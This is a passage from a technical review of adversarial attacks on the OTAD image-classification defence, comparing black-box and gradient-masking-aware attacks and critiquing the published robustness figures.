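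Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters across the image. A square patch contains more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area, so it can disturb more of the layer's outputs. On an undefended ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, an attack that changed scattered pixels with random signs needed 401 queries on average, while one that changed squares with one sign per channel needed 73. OTAD on MNIST has no convolutions. Its output depends on the image through distances to training points and inner products with their features, so there is less reason to expect squares to work well. Squares may suit the version of OTAD-T that finds neighbours with a small residual network.

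Andriushchenko and colleagues also used ℓ2 perturbations to attack an MNIST network adversarially trained for the ℓ∞ norm, a setting in which PGD suffers from gradient masking. At ε = 2, PGD with 100 random restarts reduced accuracy to 59.8%, while one run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries reduced it to 16.7%. At ε = 2.5, the figures were 36.0% and 2.4%. Square Attack can therefore expose failures that PGD misses even with many restarts. Their convergence proof covers a variant of the attack on smooth functions, so it does not apply to OTAD, which has kinks and jumps.

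The attack needs exact, comparable scores, and defenders have exploited this. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes rescaling class scores at random, which makes scores from different queries hard to compare. *RobustBlack* lists defences that add noise to queries, randomise hidden features or alter the scores to misdirect the search. These measures can hinder an outsider, but a tester with full access to the model can read the scores before the defence alters them.

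### Evolutionary search and fitted models

Nevergrad is a library of gradient-free optimisers. Its NGOpt optimiser automatically picks an algorithm, or a combination of several, based on the number of variables, the number of evaluations allowed and the number of parallel workers. Many of the algorithms it can pick are evolutionary, which means they mutate the best solutions found so far and keep the mutants that do better.

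Gai and colleagues applied NGOpt to the Carlini–Wagner loss, which combines the size of a perturbation with its effect. In a standard form, the attacker minimises

$$J(\delta) = \|\delta\|^2 + c\,\max\left(m(x+\delta),\,0\right).$$

The second term becomes zero once the model gives a wrong answer, and the search then only minimises the size of the perturbation. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. In each pass, NGOpt supplies a candidate δ, and the attacker runs OTAD on x + δ and returns J(δ) to NGOpt, which updates its internal state. In a simple evolution strategy, the candidate is the current best perturbation plus random noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel. If the candidate lowers J, it becomes the new best and σ grows; otherwise, σ shrinks.

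Gai and colleagues allowed 850 evaluations per image and set the mutation scale σ to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. On a 784-pixel image, 850 evaluations are barely enough for one finite-difference gradient. An evolutionary method that also learns which pixels to change together would have to estimate over 300,000 numbers from the same evaluations. Neither σ nor J caps the length of the final perturbation. Noise with σ = 0.1 in 784 pixels has a typical ℓ2 length of 2.8. A tester who wants a result for a stated ε therefore has to project each candidate into the allowed region. NGOpt's choice of algorithm can change between releases, so the tester should also record which release they used.

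*A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) uses past queries more systematically. It uses the BOBYQA algorithm to fit a quadratic function to the recorded losses. In each pass, the attack minimises this function in a small region around the best point found so far, queries the model at the minimum and adds the result to the record. A full quadratic in 784 pixels has 308,505 coefficients, so the attack works on small batches of pixels and changes the curvature terms as little as possible between fits.

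On CIFAR-10, with 3,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, BOBYQA's targeted attacks succeeded 1.15 times as often as Square Attack's on an undefended network, and 1.59 times as often on a network defended by distillation, which trains it on another network's softened outputs. The simpler methods needed fewer queries when the perturbation budget was large. BOBYQA is therefore attractive for small perturbations, but its quadratic passes exactly through every recorded value, so small solver errors can distort the fit badly when the recorded points are close together.

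### Searching with labels alone

RayS looks for the direction in which the label changes soonest. It considers only directions that raise or lower every pixel by the same amount, so a direction is a list of signs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, describe the loop:

1. Start with the direction that raises every pixel, and use binary search to find how far the image can move before its label changes.
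2. Divide the pixels into two halves. Reverse the signs in one half, measure the distance again, and keep the reversal only if the distance is shorter. Do the same with the other half.
3. Repeat with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks until the distance is within the budget or the queries run out.

The first seven levels involve 254 reversals, and by then the blocks on an MNIST image are about six pixels long. Since each reversal needs at least one query, a 500-query attack ends before it finishes the eighth level. Liu and colleagues identify the binary searches as the part that wastes queries. A newer attack, ADBA, saves queries by comparing two candidate directions at the same distance and measuring further only if both change the label.

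RayS handles only untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, as *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) notes. This seriously limits its use against OTAD, which Gai and colleagues tested mainly with ℓ2 budgets. With an ℓ2 budget of 3 on MNIST, RayS can change every pixel by about 0.11, but a better attack might change a few pixels much more. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction on SignHunter, a score-based attack that also searches over signs. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, their MNIST network kept 94.9% accuracy against SignHunter but only 2.4% against Square Attack.

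HopSkipJump follows the class boundary and works with ℓ2 budgets. It starts from any misclassified image and uses binary search to find a boundary point b between that image and the original. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, summarise its two alternating operations. The attack first estimates which way the boundary faces. It queries B points at a small distance r from b in random directions u_j, records s_j = +1 for a wrong label and −1 for a correct one, and computes

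$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} s_j u_j .$$

This average points towards the misclassified side. The attack steps along v, then uses binary search on the line back to the original image to find a new boundary point, which is usually closer than the last. The attack succeeds if the distance falls below ε before the queries run out.

Sign-OPT combines the two ideas by estimating how the distance to the boundary changes with the direction of the ray. It tilts the ray slightly and checks the label at the old distance, which avoids a binary search for the exact new distance. If the label is wrong, the boundary is nearer along the new ray, and if it is correct, the boundary is farther away. One query therefore gives the sign of the change. Liu and colleagues give 200 as the usual number of random tilts per step.

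All three methods work on models that hide or distort their scores, but they get little information from each query. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that the best score-based attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands. Random labels near the boundary can also mislead these methods. Binary search assumes that a ray crosses the boundary once, but OTAD's jumps may cause several crossings. The search then finds one of them, not necessarily the nearest.

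A label-only attack on OTAD can start at a training image from another class. The line from that image to the original passes through regions with different neighbour sets, some of which include training points from the other class. Small random changes to the original image might never reach the regions with those sets.

### How the strongest methods compare

Liu and colleagues compared label-only attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet photographs and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Their own method, DPAttack, chooses its first direction from the image's frequency statistics, then reverses blocks that follow that direction's pattern. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded.

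| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 66.0 |
| 500 | 20.5 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three sign-based methods perform equally well with 5,000 queries, but with 100, DPAttack succeeds more than two and a half times as often as RayS. The choice of attack therefore matters most when each query takes a lot of computation, as it does with an embedded solver.

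HopSkipJump does better in Xu and colleagues' ℓ2 comparison, which measures the average length of the perturbation each attack found after a given number of queries. On Inception-v4, an ImageNet network, HopSkipJump's average fell from 44.5 after 2,000 queries to 11.7 after 10,000. Xu and colleagues' basic method, which adds momentum to the search, reached 9.3 after 10,000, slightly worse than Sign-OPT's 8.8. When the method also used gradients from two similar networks, its average was 9.9 after 2,000 queries and 3.1 after 10,000. When it instead searched a smaller space of low-resolution perturbations, its average after 10,000 was 3.9. On this model, the gradients from similar networks and the smaller search space helped much more than momentum did.

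Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found a similar advantage when they compared 29 query-based attacks in *BlackboxBench*. They ranked MCG first among score-based attacks and CISA first among label-only ones, and both use substitute networks to guide the search. Against OTAD, the substitute would be the original network or CIP-net, which would have the same weaknesses here as in BPDA. Liu and colleagues warn that such attacks become much less effective when the substitute's architecture differs from the target's.

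Square Attack remains the usual choice when the tester has scores but no good substitute. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), which used it as a strong reference, it succeeded on all 100 images tested from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Robust networks are much harder to attack. In *RobustBlack*, Square Attack was the strongest black-box attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but it succeeded on only 16.1% of images at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, compared with 43.8% for AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack. On Swin-L, a larger and more robust network, the rates were 8.7% and 26.0%. Where gradients work, a test with Square Attack alone can therefore miss about two thirds of the images that a full test breaks. The corresponding share for solver-based models is unknown because there is no equally reliable gradient attack to compare with.

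### Flat regions and jumps

Flat regions in a solver's output affect these methods differently. In the one-dimensional example, OTAD's output stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.25, and the class changes at 0.5. An attack that starts at x = 0.1 with a budget of 0.5 may search from −0.4 to 0.6. A forward difference with a step below 0.15 compares two equal outputs and returns zero, as does SPSA with c below 0.15. A uniform draw from the allowed interval lands past the class boundary one time in ten, so 22 draws have a 90% chance of finding an adversarial example. Square Attack would do better, because in one dimension it tries only the two ends of the interval, and the upper end is past the class boundary.

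The success of Gaussian mutations depends on their scale. With σ = 0.2, a mutation from x = 0.1 has a 2.3% chance of crossing the class boundary and a 23% chance of at least leaving the flat region in the right direction. With σ = 0.1, the chances fall to 0.003% and 7%. In a flat region the margin is constant, so only the ‖δ‖² term of the Carlini–Wagner loss varies, and it shrinks as candidates move closer to the original image. An evolutionary search can therefore settle at the starting point even when a larger move would succeed. A tester can prevent this by minimising the margin alone within a fixed limit on perturbation size.

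Square Attack has no such penalty, but it accepts a proposal only if the margin strictly falls. In a flat region it rejects every proposal until one reaches a lower margin in one step. A tester could change the rule to accept ties, which would let the search move across the flat region. Label-only attacks don't need this change, because they already work with labels, which change only at class boundaries. They measure the distance to the boundary, which can vary with direction even where the model's output is flat.

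Random search, like random starting points, loses much of its advantage in a high-dimensional image space. For OTAD, a tester can reduce the dimension. If l = 0 and the neighbour set and its values u_i are fixed, only movement along the differences between the neighbours' features can change the solver's answer, and ten neighbours give at most nine independent directions. A random perturbation confined to these directions moves about a third of its length along any one of them, compared with 1/28 for a random perturbation of all 784 pixels. If leaving a flat region takes a move of 0.15 in one specific direction, the typical perturbation length needed falls from 4.2 to 0.45.

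Estimating a gradient by finite differences also takes only ten queries in this smaller space, and the attacker can use steps long enough to cross flat regions. However, these directions do not show which training points might enter the neighbour set. The attacker must update the directions whenever the set changes, and needs other proposals, such as moves towards training images from rival classes, to change the set deliberately.

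Random search doesn't assume that the output is continuous, so jumps between neighbour sets don't hinder it. Jumps can even help finite differences. In the version of the example with a third training point, the output is 0 just below x = 0.4 and 0.3 just above it. A forward difference from 0.395 with a step of 0.01 gives a slope of 31. The true slope at 0.395 is zero, but the estimate points towards the class boundary.

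### Errors from the solver

A solver stops when its answer is accurate enough, so each output contains a small error. Suppose that this error is at most η and that the slope of the true function changes at a rate of at most M. A forward difference with step h then has two sources of error. Treating the function as a straight line over the step contributes up to Mh/2, and the solver's errors at the two points contribute up to 2η/h. The total is at most

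$$\frac{Mh}{2}+\frac{2\eta}{h}.$$

A shorter step reduces the first part and increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best step, h = 2√(η/M), and a total of 2√(ηM). With M = 1 and η = 10⁻⁸, the best step is 0.0002 and the error is at most 0.0002. With η = 10⁻³, both values rise to about 0.06. Increasing the solver's error by a factor of 100,000 therefore increases the gradient's error bound by a factor of about 316.

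The relevant η is the error in the scores, which can be much larger than the solver's stated tolerance. If OTAD's solver stops when v, the quantity that the QCP minimises, is within γ of its minimum, the feature z′ can still be √(2Lγ) from the exact answer. With L = 2 and γ = 10⁻⁸, that is 0.0002, or 20,000 times the tolerance on v. The actual error may be far smaller than this worst case. A tester can measure it by solving the problem again with a much tighter tolerance.

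Because OTAD's output is piecewise linear, M is zero between kinks, so a longer step reduces the error in the estimate until the step crosses a kink. In the one-dimensional example at x = 0.4, where the true slope is 2, an output error of 10⁻³ can shift the estimate by 2 if h = 0.001 but only by 0.2 if h = 0.01.

In a flat region, solver errors can make the estimated slope nonzero. With a solver error of up to η = 10⁻⁸ and a step of h = 10⁻⁶, the estimate can be as large as 0.02 in either direction. PGD under the ℓ∞ norm would take a full step because of this error. Repeating the query does not help if the solver is deterministic, because it returns the same error each time. The tester can instead average over slightly different images or treat any output difference below 2η as zero.

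Random search is less sensitive because it never divides by h. Square Attack can wrongly accept or reject a proposal only when the two margins differ by less than twice the error in the margin. Label-only attacks can go wrong only very close to a boundary. With an output error of 10⁻³ and a slope of 2, the apparent boundary in the example moves by at most 0.0005.

### What the queries cost

OTAD-T takes 1.96 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so an attack that makes 2,000 queries on each of 1,000 images, one query at a time, takes about 45 days. The table uses Gai and colleagues' average running times to extend this calculation to other query limits, ImageNet and OTAD-T-NN.

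| Model and data | Seconds per query | 500 queries per image | 2,000 queries per image | 10,000 queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTAD-T, CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 11 days | 45 days | 227 days |
| OTAD-T, ImageNet | 11.2 | 65 days | 259 days | 3.5 years |
| OTAD-T-NN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0046 | 38 minutes | 2.6 hours | 13 hours |
| OTAD-T-NN, ImageNet | 0.0138 | 1.9 hours | 7.7 hours | 38 hours |

These are upper limits, because an attack can stop at the first success. It uses its full allowance on every image where it fails, so a test takes the most queries when the model appears robust. That gives testers a reason to set a low query limit, which makes the model appear more robust. Against OTAD on MNIST at ε = 3, Square Attack left 56.3% accuracy with 500 queries and 41.6% with 2,000, so the lower limit would have overstated the model's robustness.

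Tests of ordinary networks use far more queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image on ImageNet. For their hardest MNIST models, they ran Square Attack 50 times with 20,000 queries each, for a total of up to a million queries per image. At OTAD-T's speed on CIFAR-10, a million queries on one image would take 23 days.

Parallel runs reduce the waiting time but not the total computation. Attacks on different images are independent, so 45 machines could finish the 45-day test in about a day if each ran the solver at the same speed. With one machine per image, the test takes at least as long as a single attack, which is about 65 minutes for 2,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 6.2 hours on ImageNet. Reducing the time further requires parallel queries within an attack. Finite differences, SPSA and HopSkipJump's boundary estimates allow this because they choose many query points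 in advance. Square Attack needs the result of each query to choose the next one, although separate restarts can run in parallel. Solver times on ImageNet also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 10.8 seconds, so one slow solve often delays a whole batch of parallel queries.

Reusing results can reduce the total computation time. For OTAD-T on ImageNet, finding the neighbours takes 0.02 seconds, the first optimisation problem 1.6 seconds and the QCP 9.5 seconds. The first problem does not involve the query image directly, so a tester can store the values u_i for each ordered list of neighbours and reuse them until the list changes. This saves up to 14% of the time per query.

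Solving the QCP as the equivalent QP over the neighbours' weights saves much more time, because OTAD-T then has 10 unknowns instead of the tens of thousands in its feature vector. The inner products between features are slow to compute, but they can be reused until the neighbour set changes. If the reduced problem and the remaining steps took 0.01 seconds per query, 2,000 queries on each of 1,000 images would take under six hours. This method returns the same feature up to solver error, and the tester can confirm each successful image on the original code.

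A warm start begins a solve from the previous answer, which helps when consecutive images differ only slightly. Active-set and simplex solvers can benefit a lot, because the active constraints often stay the same. Interior-point solvers usually benefit much less. Warm starts are safe for the QCP but not for OTAD's first problem, which has many valid solutions. Starting from the previous solution could change which u_i the solver returns, and the tester would then be attacking a slightly different model whose answers depended on the order of the queries.

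An attack can also take its starting points from a substitute model, as in the hybrid attacks Suya and colleagues describe. For OTAD-T, a tester could first attack OTAD-T-NN, then start the search on the real solver from the resulting perturbations. A poor starting point only wastes some queries.

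## What the attacks on the OTAD defence found

Gai and colleagues, who designed OTAD, appear to be the only group to have published attack results on it as of early December 2026. Unless the text names the first version, from August 2024, the figures below come from the revised paper, which uses larger models and stronger attacks. Gai and colleagues estimated robust accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen test samples, so sampling error alone can shift a figure by up to about three percentage points either way. They mainly used ℓ2 budgets because OTAD measures distance in ℓ2.

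### Handwritten digits

The evolutionary optimiser NGOpt, using 850 evaluations per image, reduced OTAD's accuracy on MNIST to 81.3% at a mutation scale of σ = 0.1, 73.4% at 0.15 and 63.2% at 0.2. These figures are not robust accuracies for any stated perturbation budget, because σ does not limit the final perturbation. Gai and colleagues attribute the attack's failures to OTAD's small Lipschitz constant, but the short search explains them at least as well.

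The other two attacks had stated budgets. BPDA ran 100 PGD steps using the original network's gradient in place of the solver's, and Square Attack had 2,000 queries per image. An ℓ2 budget of 3 lets the attacker turn nine pixels from black to white, or change more pixels by smaller amounts. The table gives the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly.

| Model | Unaltered | PGD, ε = 2 | Square, ε = 2 | PGD, ε = 3 | Square, ε = 3 |
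|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTAD | 96.3 | 95.2 | 63.0 | 94.7 | 41.6 |
| SOC+ | 96.0 | 95.2 | 56.4 | 94.9 | 26.1 |
| ℓ∞-distance net | 98.5 | 78.4 | 14.0 | 71.5 | 16.3 |
| APE-GAN | 93.3 | 70.3 | 4.2 | 26.8 | 0.2 |
| PGD adversarial training | 98.6 | 12.3 | 25.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

SOC+ is an ordinary differentiable network whose layers keep its Lipschitz constant at or below 1. The ℓ∞-distance net is built from units that output the largest difference between their inputs and their weights. APE-GAN cleans the image with a generative network before classifying it. The PGD attack on APE-GAN used BPDA with the identity function as the substitute.

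At ε = 3, BPDA succeeded on fewer than 2% of images against OTAD, while Square Attack succeeded on more than half. OTAD's robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 41.6%, and the 94.7% measured with BPDA mainly reflects a failed attack. Athalye and colleagues list two warning signs of gradient masking that are relevant here, a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one and a larger budget bringing no more success. When ε rose from 2 to 3, BPDA gained only half a point, while Square Attack gained 21.4 points.

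The solver may not be the cause, because SOC+ has no solver and shows an even larger gap between the two attacks, 68.8 points compared with 53.1 for OTAD. PGD attacked SOC+ with its exact gradient, which should not shrink on its way back to the pixels because the model's orthogonal layers preserve its length. On CIFAR-10, PGD left SOC+ with 45.9% accuracy and AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, left it with 41.8%, so that model's gradients were clearly usable. This points to a problem with the PGD run on MNIST or with the MNIST model, and the same problem could have affected the attack on OTAD.

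The PGD code did work on the adversarially trained network, where it beat Square Attack at both budgets. One possible explanation is that the code multiplied the raw gradient by a fixed step size without first scaling it to unit length. Such an attack would barely change an image on a model with small gradients but would work well on one with large gradients. A tester can check this by measuring the final perturbations. If they are much shorter than 3, PGD did not use its full budget. A competent PGD attack can also fail on an MNIST network that has no solver, as Andriushchenko and colleagues found with their ℓ∞-trained network.

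The ℓ∞-distance net's accuracy under Square Attack rose from 14.0% to 16.3% when the perturbation budget grew to ε = 3, although true robust accuracy cannot rise with that budget. Sampling error could explain the difference if the two runs used different images. If they used the same images, the search at ε = 3 missed successes that the run with the smaller budget had found, and a tester should count those at ε = 3 too. Such a miss would mean that 2,000 queries were too few for that model. They may also have been too few for OTAD, whose accuracy was still falling between 500 and 2,000 queries.

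Some conclusions about OTAD's design also depend on these attacks. Gai and colleagues recommend a difference L − l slightly below the original network's Lipschitz constant, but they measured robustness in that experiment with BPDA at ε = 3. At the default setting, BPDA misses most of the adversarial examples that Square Attack finds, so the recommendation needs to be checked with Square Attack.

They did use Square Attack, with 500 queries, to test whether OTAD needs a network with residual connections. On MNIST at ε = 3, accuracy under attack was 56.3% with residual connections and 59.3% without, a difference within sampling error. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, it was 56.1% with them and 47.6% without at ε = 2. That gap is too large to be sampling error, and it gives the transport theory some support on harder data. But a longer search might narrow the gap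 if residual connections only slow the attack down.

### Artificial data with a known limit

The artificial data that Gai and colleagues used to study OTAD's dependence on neighbours also allow a check on BPDA. They drew each class's mean μ_k at random from the unit sphere, gave every class the same bell-shaped spread around its mean, and then attacked OTAD with BPDA and PGD at ε = 1.

| Spread | Accuracy on unaltered points (%) | Accuracy under BPDA, ε = 1 (%) |
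|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 0.2 | 99.44 | 75.78 |
| 0.3 | 78.69 | 35.44 |
| 0.4 | 70.52 | 20.73 |
| 0.5 | 55.42 | 14.61 |
| 0.6 | 48.28 | 12.23 |

No classifier can be as robust as the first two rows suggest. Every mean lies on the unit sphere, so it has length 1, and an attacker with a budget of 1 can subtract it from the point. What remains is x − μ_k, which has the same distribution for every class and carries no information about where the point came from. For any classifier f,

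$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;P\big(f(x-\mu_k)=k\big)\;\le\;\max_k P(k).$$

With m equally common classes, the limit is 1/m, which is at most 50%. If the experiment followed its description, BPDA missed adversarial examples for at least about half of the points at a spread of 0.1 and about a quarter at 0.2. At the smallest spread, these examples should not be hard to find. Two random means are typically about 1.41 apart, so moving a typical point about 0.71 towards another class's mean makes it equally far from both means, and the attacker is allowed to move it further.

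This failure doesn't depend on Square Attack or on anything specific to MNIST. It also fits BPDA's inability to account for changes in the neighbour set. At a small spread, nearly all of a point's neighbours belong to one class, so an attack has to change the set to succeed. At larger spreads, the neighbours come from several classes, so an attack can succeed without changing the set, and BPDA does much better. A badly tuned PGD run could also contribute to the failure.

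### Gene expression and wine quality

Gai and colleagues also tested OTAD on two datasets that don't consist of images. One records the activity of 500 genes in each of 82,122 retinal cells, and the task is to sort the cells into seven types. At ε = 1, BPDA reduced OTAD's accuracy from 86.6% to 73.9%, while PGD reduced an adversarially trained network's from 81.6% to 67.9%. OTAD lost slightly less accuracy, but BPDA had only an approximate gradient for OTAD, while PGD had the network's exact gradient.

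The other data set is for predicting the quality scores of 1,599 red wines from 11 chemical and sensory measurements. OTAD had lower error than adversarial training in six of nine comparisons, across three error measures and three perturbation sizes. Its mean squared error was higher at sizes 0.1 and 0.2 but lower at 0.5 (0.519 against 0.544). The attack was non-adaptive, meaning it was not designed around how the defence works, so these results show little about how well OTAD resists an attacker who knows it is in use.

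### The search for neighbours on CIFAR-10

OTAD-T, the Transformer version, finds neighbours with a separate network, the DML-net. The tests on CIFAR-10 used ε = 0.5. BPDA with 20 PGD steps had little effect on either of the two main versions.

Gai and colleagues also attacked the DML-net, using PGD to alter an image so that the network's output moves away from its original position, in no particular direction. OTAD-T then looks up the altered image's neighbours, often finds training images from other classes, and averages their features. The table compares the two attacks.

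| Network that finds the neighbours | Unaltered (%) | BPDA (%) | Attack on the neighbour network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-block ResNet | 91.2 | 86.1 | 9.5 |
| Two-layer convolutional network | 58.3 | – | 9.8 |
| One-block vision Transformer | 49.3 | – | 35.8 |
| One attention block | 60.6 | 59.0 | 49.6 |

The most accurate version of OTAD-T therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 9.5%, although its accuracy under BPDA was 86.1%. The attention version loses much less accuracy, but it starts from a far lower level.

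The successful attack also takes little compute. The DML-net is an ordinary differentiable network, so the attack can compute its gradient exactly and does not have to differentiate the solver. The tester runs the solver only once per image, to check whether the label has changed, compared with 20 times for BPDA. A targeted version that pulls the output towards training images of a chosen rival class might lower the accuracies further.

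BPDA's results at larger budgets suggested that it was a weak test of the defence. Raising ε from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced the ResNet version's accuracy only from 86.1% to 79.9%, and the attention version's from 59.0% to 57.9%. The attack on the neighbour network lowered the ResNet version's accuracy far more at ε = 0.5 than BPDA did at 1.5.

The neighbour attack also reverses the comparison with adversarial training. On MNIST, the adversarially trained networks were trained on ℓ∞ perturbations but tested with ℓ2 attacks. This favours OTAD because, as Athalye and colleagues note, training on ℓ∞ examples alone gives only limited robustness under other norms. For CIFAR-10, the revised OTAD paper adds networks trained on ℓ2 perturbations. The best of them has an accuracy of 89.4% on unaltered images and 74.1% under PGD, so OTAD-T's 86.1% under BPDA looks better. But that network scores 71.7% under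 AutoAttack, well above either main version of OTAD-T when the attack targets its neighbour search.

### AutoAttack on the stand-in

Gradient attacks can run directly on OTAD-T-NN, which uses CIP-net instead of the solver. Gai and colleagues used the standard version of AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, a form of PGD that adds momentum and adjusts its own step size, with 100 steps.
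- APGD on a rescaled margin, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also aimed at nine classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The rescaled margin helps against one common kind of masking. If a network's scores are very large, the cross-entropy loss of a correctly classified image is almost flat and its gradient nearly disappears. The second APGD attack therefore maximises

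$$-\frac{f_y-f_t}{f_{(1)}-\tfrac12\left(f_{(3)}+f_{(4)}\right)},$$

where f_y is the true class's score, f_t is the target class's score, and f_(1), f_(3) and f_(4) are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same factor leaves this ratio unchanged.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the ResNet version of OTAD-T-NN from 91.1% to 76.3% and that of the attention version from 61.9% to 31.3%. BPDA reduced them only to 85.8% and 60.4%, which is 9.5 and 29.1 points higher than under AutoAttack. For the sixteen adversarially trained networks in the same comparison, accuracy was between 1.4 and 6.6 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. PGD used exact gradients on those networks, so the larger gaps for OTAD-T-NN are probably due in part to BPDA's poor substitute for the exact gradient.

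Even 76.3% is probably too high for the stand-in. In their ResNet versions, OTAD-T-NN finds its neighbours with the same kind of network as OTAD-T, which kept only 9.5% when the attack targeted that network. If the two models share the trained network, a perturbation that brings in neighbours from the wrong class would do so in both. AutoAttack could easily miss such perturbations because its gradients treat the neighbours as fixed. CIP-net also receives the image itself, so it might sometimes recover the right answer from misleading neighbours. Running the 1,000 altered images through OTAD-T-NN would settle this and take about five seconds of computing time.

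In the first version of the paper, Gai and colleagues tested the stand-in with plain PGD and exact gradients. The ResNet version's accuracy fell from 88.4% on unaltered images to 88.0%, and the attention version's from 62.2% to 60.2%. BPDA had reduced the same models to 81.5% and 54.1%. The stand-in's gradient was therefore less useful to the attacker than the original network's gradient, although it was the exact derivative of the model under attack apart from the choice of neighbours. This resembles gradient masking, even though the stand-in has no solver. In that version, Gai and colleagues nevertheless took PGD's failure as evidence that masking was not the main reason for OTAD's robustness.

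### Smaller training sets on ImageNet

ImageNet's training set is so large that Gai and colleagues searched only a random subset of it for neighbours, with 50, 10, 5 or 1 images per class. The neighbour network was a large pretrained vision Transformer. Gai and colleagues attacked the solver version with BPDA and the stand-in with AutoAttack, using a perturbation budget of ε = 2 for both.

| Training images per class | Solver version, unaltered (%) | Solver version, BPDA (%) | Stand-in, unaltered (%) | Stand-in, AutoAttack (%) |
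|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.8 | 68.1 | 78.8 | 63.6 |
| 10 | 78.0 | 67.6 | 77.4 | 58.6 |
| 5 | 68.4 | 56.2 | 65.0 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 24.2 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 0.1 |

The two tests give fairly similar results with 50 images per class. With one image per class, the solver version keeps nine tenths of its correct answers under BPDA, while the stand-in keeps almost none under AutoAttack.

OTAD-T's use of ten neighbours may explain why the stand-in's accuracy collapses when the number of images per class drops from 10 to 5. With 10 images per class, all ten neighbours can belong to the correct class. With 5, at least half must come from other classes, and with 1, at least nine must. An attacker can then exploit the features of those other classes without changing the neighbour set, and can use gradients to work out how.

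The solver version has the same mixed neighbours but no comparable fall under BPDA. The solver may weight mixed neighbours far more robustly than CIP-net, or BPDA may have missed the adversarial examples, as it did on the artificial data. Running the solver version once on each of AutoAttack's 1,000 images would take about three hours. If most of the images from the two smallest sets also fooled it, that would show that BPDA had missed adversarial examples. If few did, both explanations would remain possible, because perturbations that exploit CIP-net's errors need not affect the solver.

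For the larger training sets, the neighbour search is again the untested risk. Gai and colleagues' main results include an attack on the neighbour network only for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet network was a standard pretrained one, and such networks usually have little resistance to adversarial examples. The figures of 68.1% and 63.6% may therefore fall sharply under such an attack.

### Does masking explain OTAD's robustness?

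Gai and colleagues argue that gradient masking is not the main reason for OTAD's robustness, because OTAD-T-NN, a differentiable version without the solver, still keeps 76.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. If OTAD were robust only because the solver blocks backpropagation, this version should have been easy to break. The result is some evidence against that explanation.

However, differentiability is weaker evidence than the argument requires, because a fully differentiable model can still mislead gradient-based attacks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a defence that places a fully differentiable network in front of the classifier. On CIFAR-10, a randomised ensemble of such models kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack designed for this defence.

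The published tests also do not show whether the stand-in and OTAD-T fail on the same images. For the attention version, AutoAttack halves the stand-in's accuracy, so the stand-in itself may not be robust.

Gai and colleagues also trained CIP-net with different values of α, the weight given to the solver's answers relative to the original network's features. Comparing these models gives a rough measure of what the solver contributes. All of them labelled about 91% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.5, accuracy was 76.3% for the model trained on the solver's answers alone (α = 1), 71.7% at α = 0.2 and 65.8% for the model trained without them (α = 0).

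They conclude that the robustness derives primarily from the optimisation problem. Its role seems smaller than that, since learning from the solver adds 10.5 points to a model that already keeps 65.8%. Without ever using a solver's answer, that model does better under AutoAttack than 13 of the 16 adversarially trained networks in the comparison. Most of the apparent robustness must have another source. The stored neighbours may genuinely stabilise the output, or AutoAttack may be failing because its gradients don't reflect how the neighbour set changes.

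The first version of the paper reported a much larger effect. With the attention block as the neighbour network, accuracy under PGD fell from 60.2% at α = 1 to 37.8% at α = 0.5 and 19.7% at α = 0, which suggests that the solver's answers added about 40 points. But plain PGD was a weaker attack than BPDA on the α = 1 model, so the 60.2% was too high, and some of the 40 points may come from masked gradients rather than robustness. The two experiments differ in the network, the attack and the neighbour search, so comparing them does not show which difference matters most.

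The attack on the neighbour network is the clearest evidence against the claim for the ResNet version of OTAD-T. At least 90% of the test images either have adversarial examples or are misclassified unaltered, yet the gradient used in BPDA led to very few of those examples. This meets the definition of gradient masking. However, the missing information is about the choice of neighbours, and the exact derivative of the solver would not supply it. Gai and colleagues can therefore be right that the solver is not the main thing hiding OTAD-T's weaknesses, even though the model as a whole masks its gradients.

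They consider the DML-net the weak point and propose replacing it with a robust one, which would leave the rest of the design intact. The attention version shows that a different neighbour network can limit the damage, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 30 points lower than the ResNet version's. None of the four networks tested gave OTAD-T both high accuracy and resistance to the neighbour attack. Methods for training robust distance networks exist, and one of them might do better.

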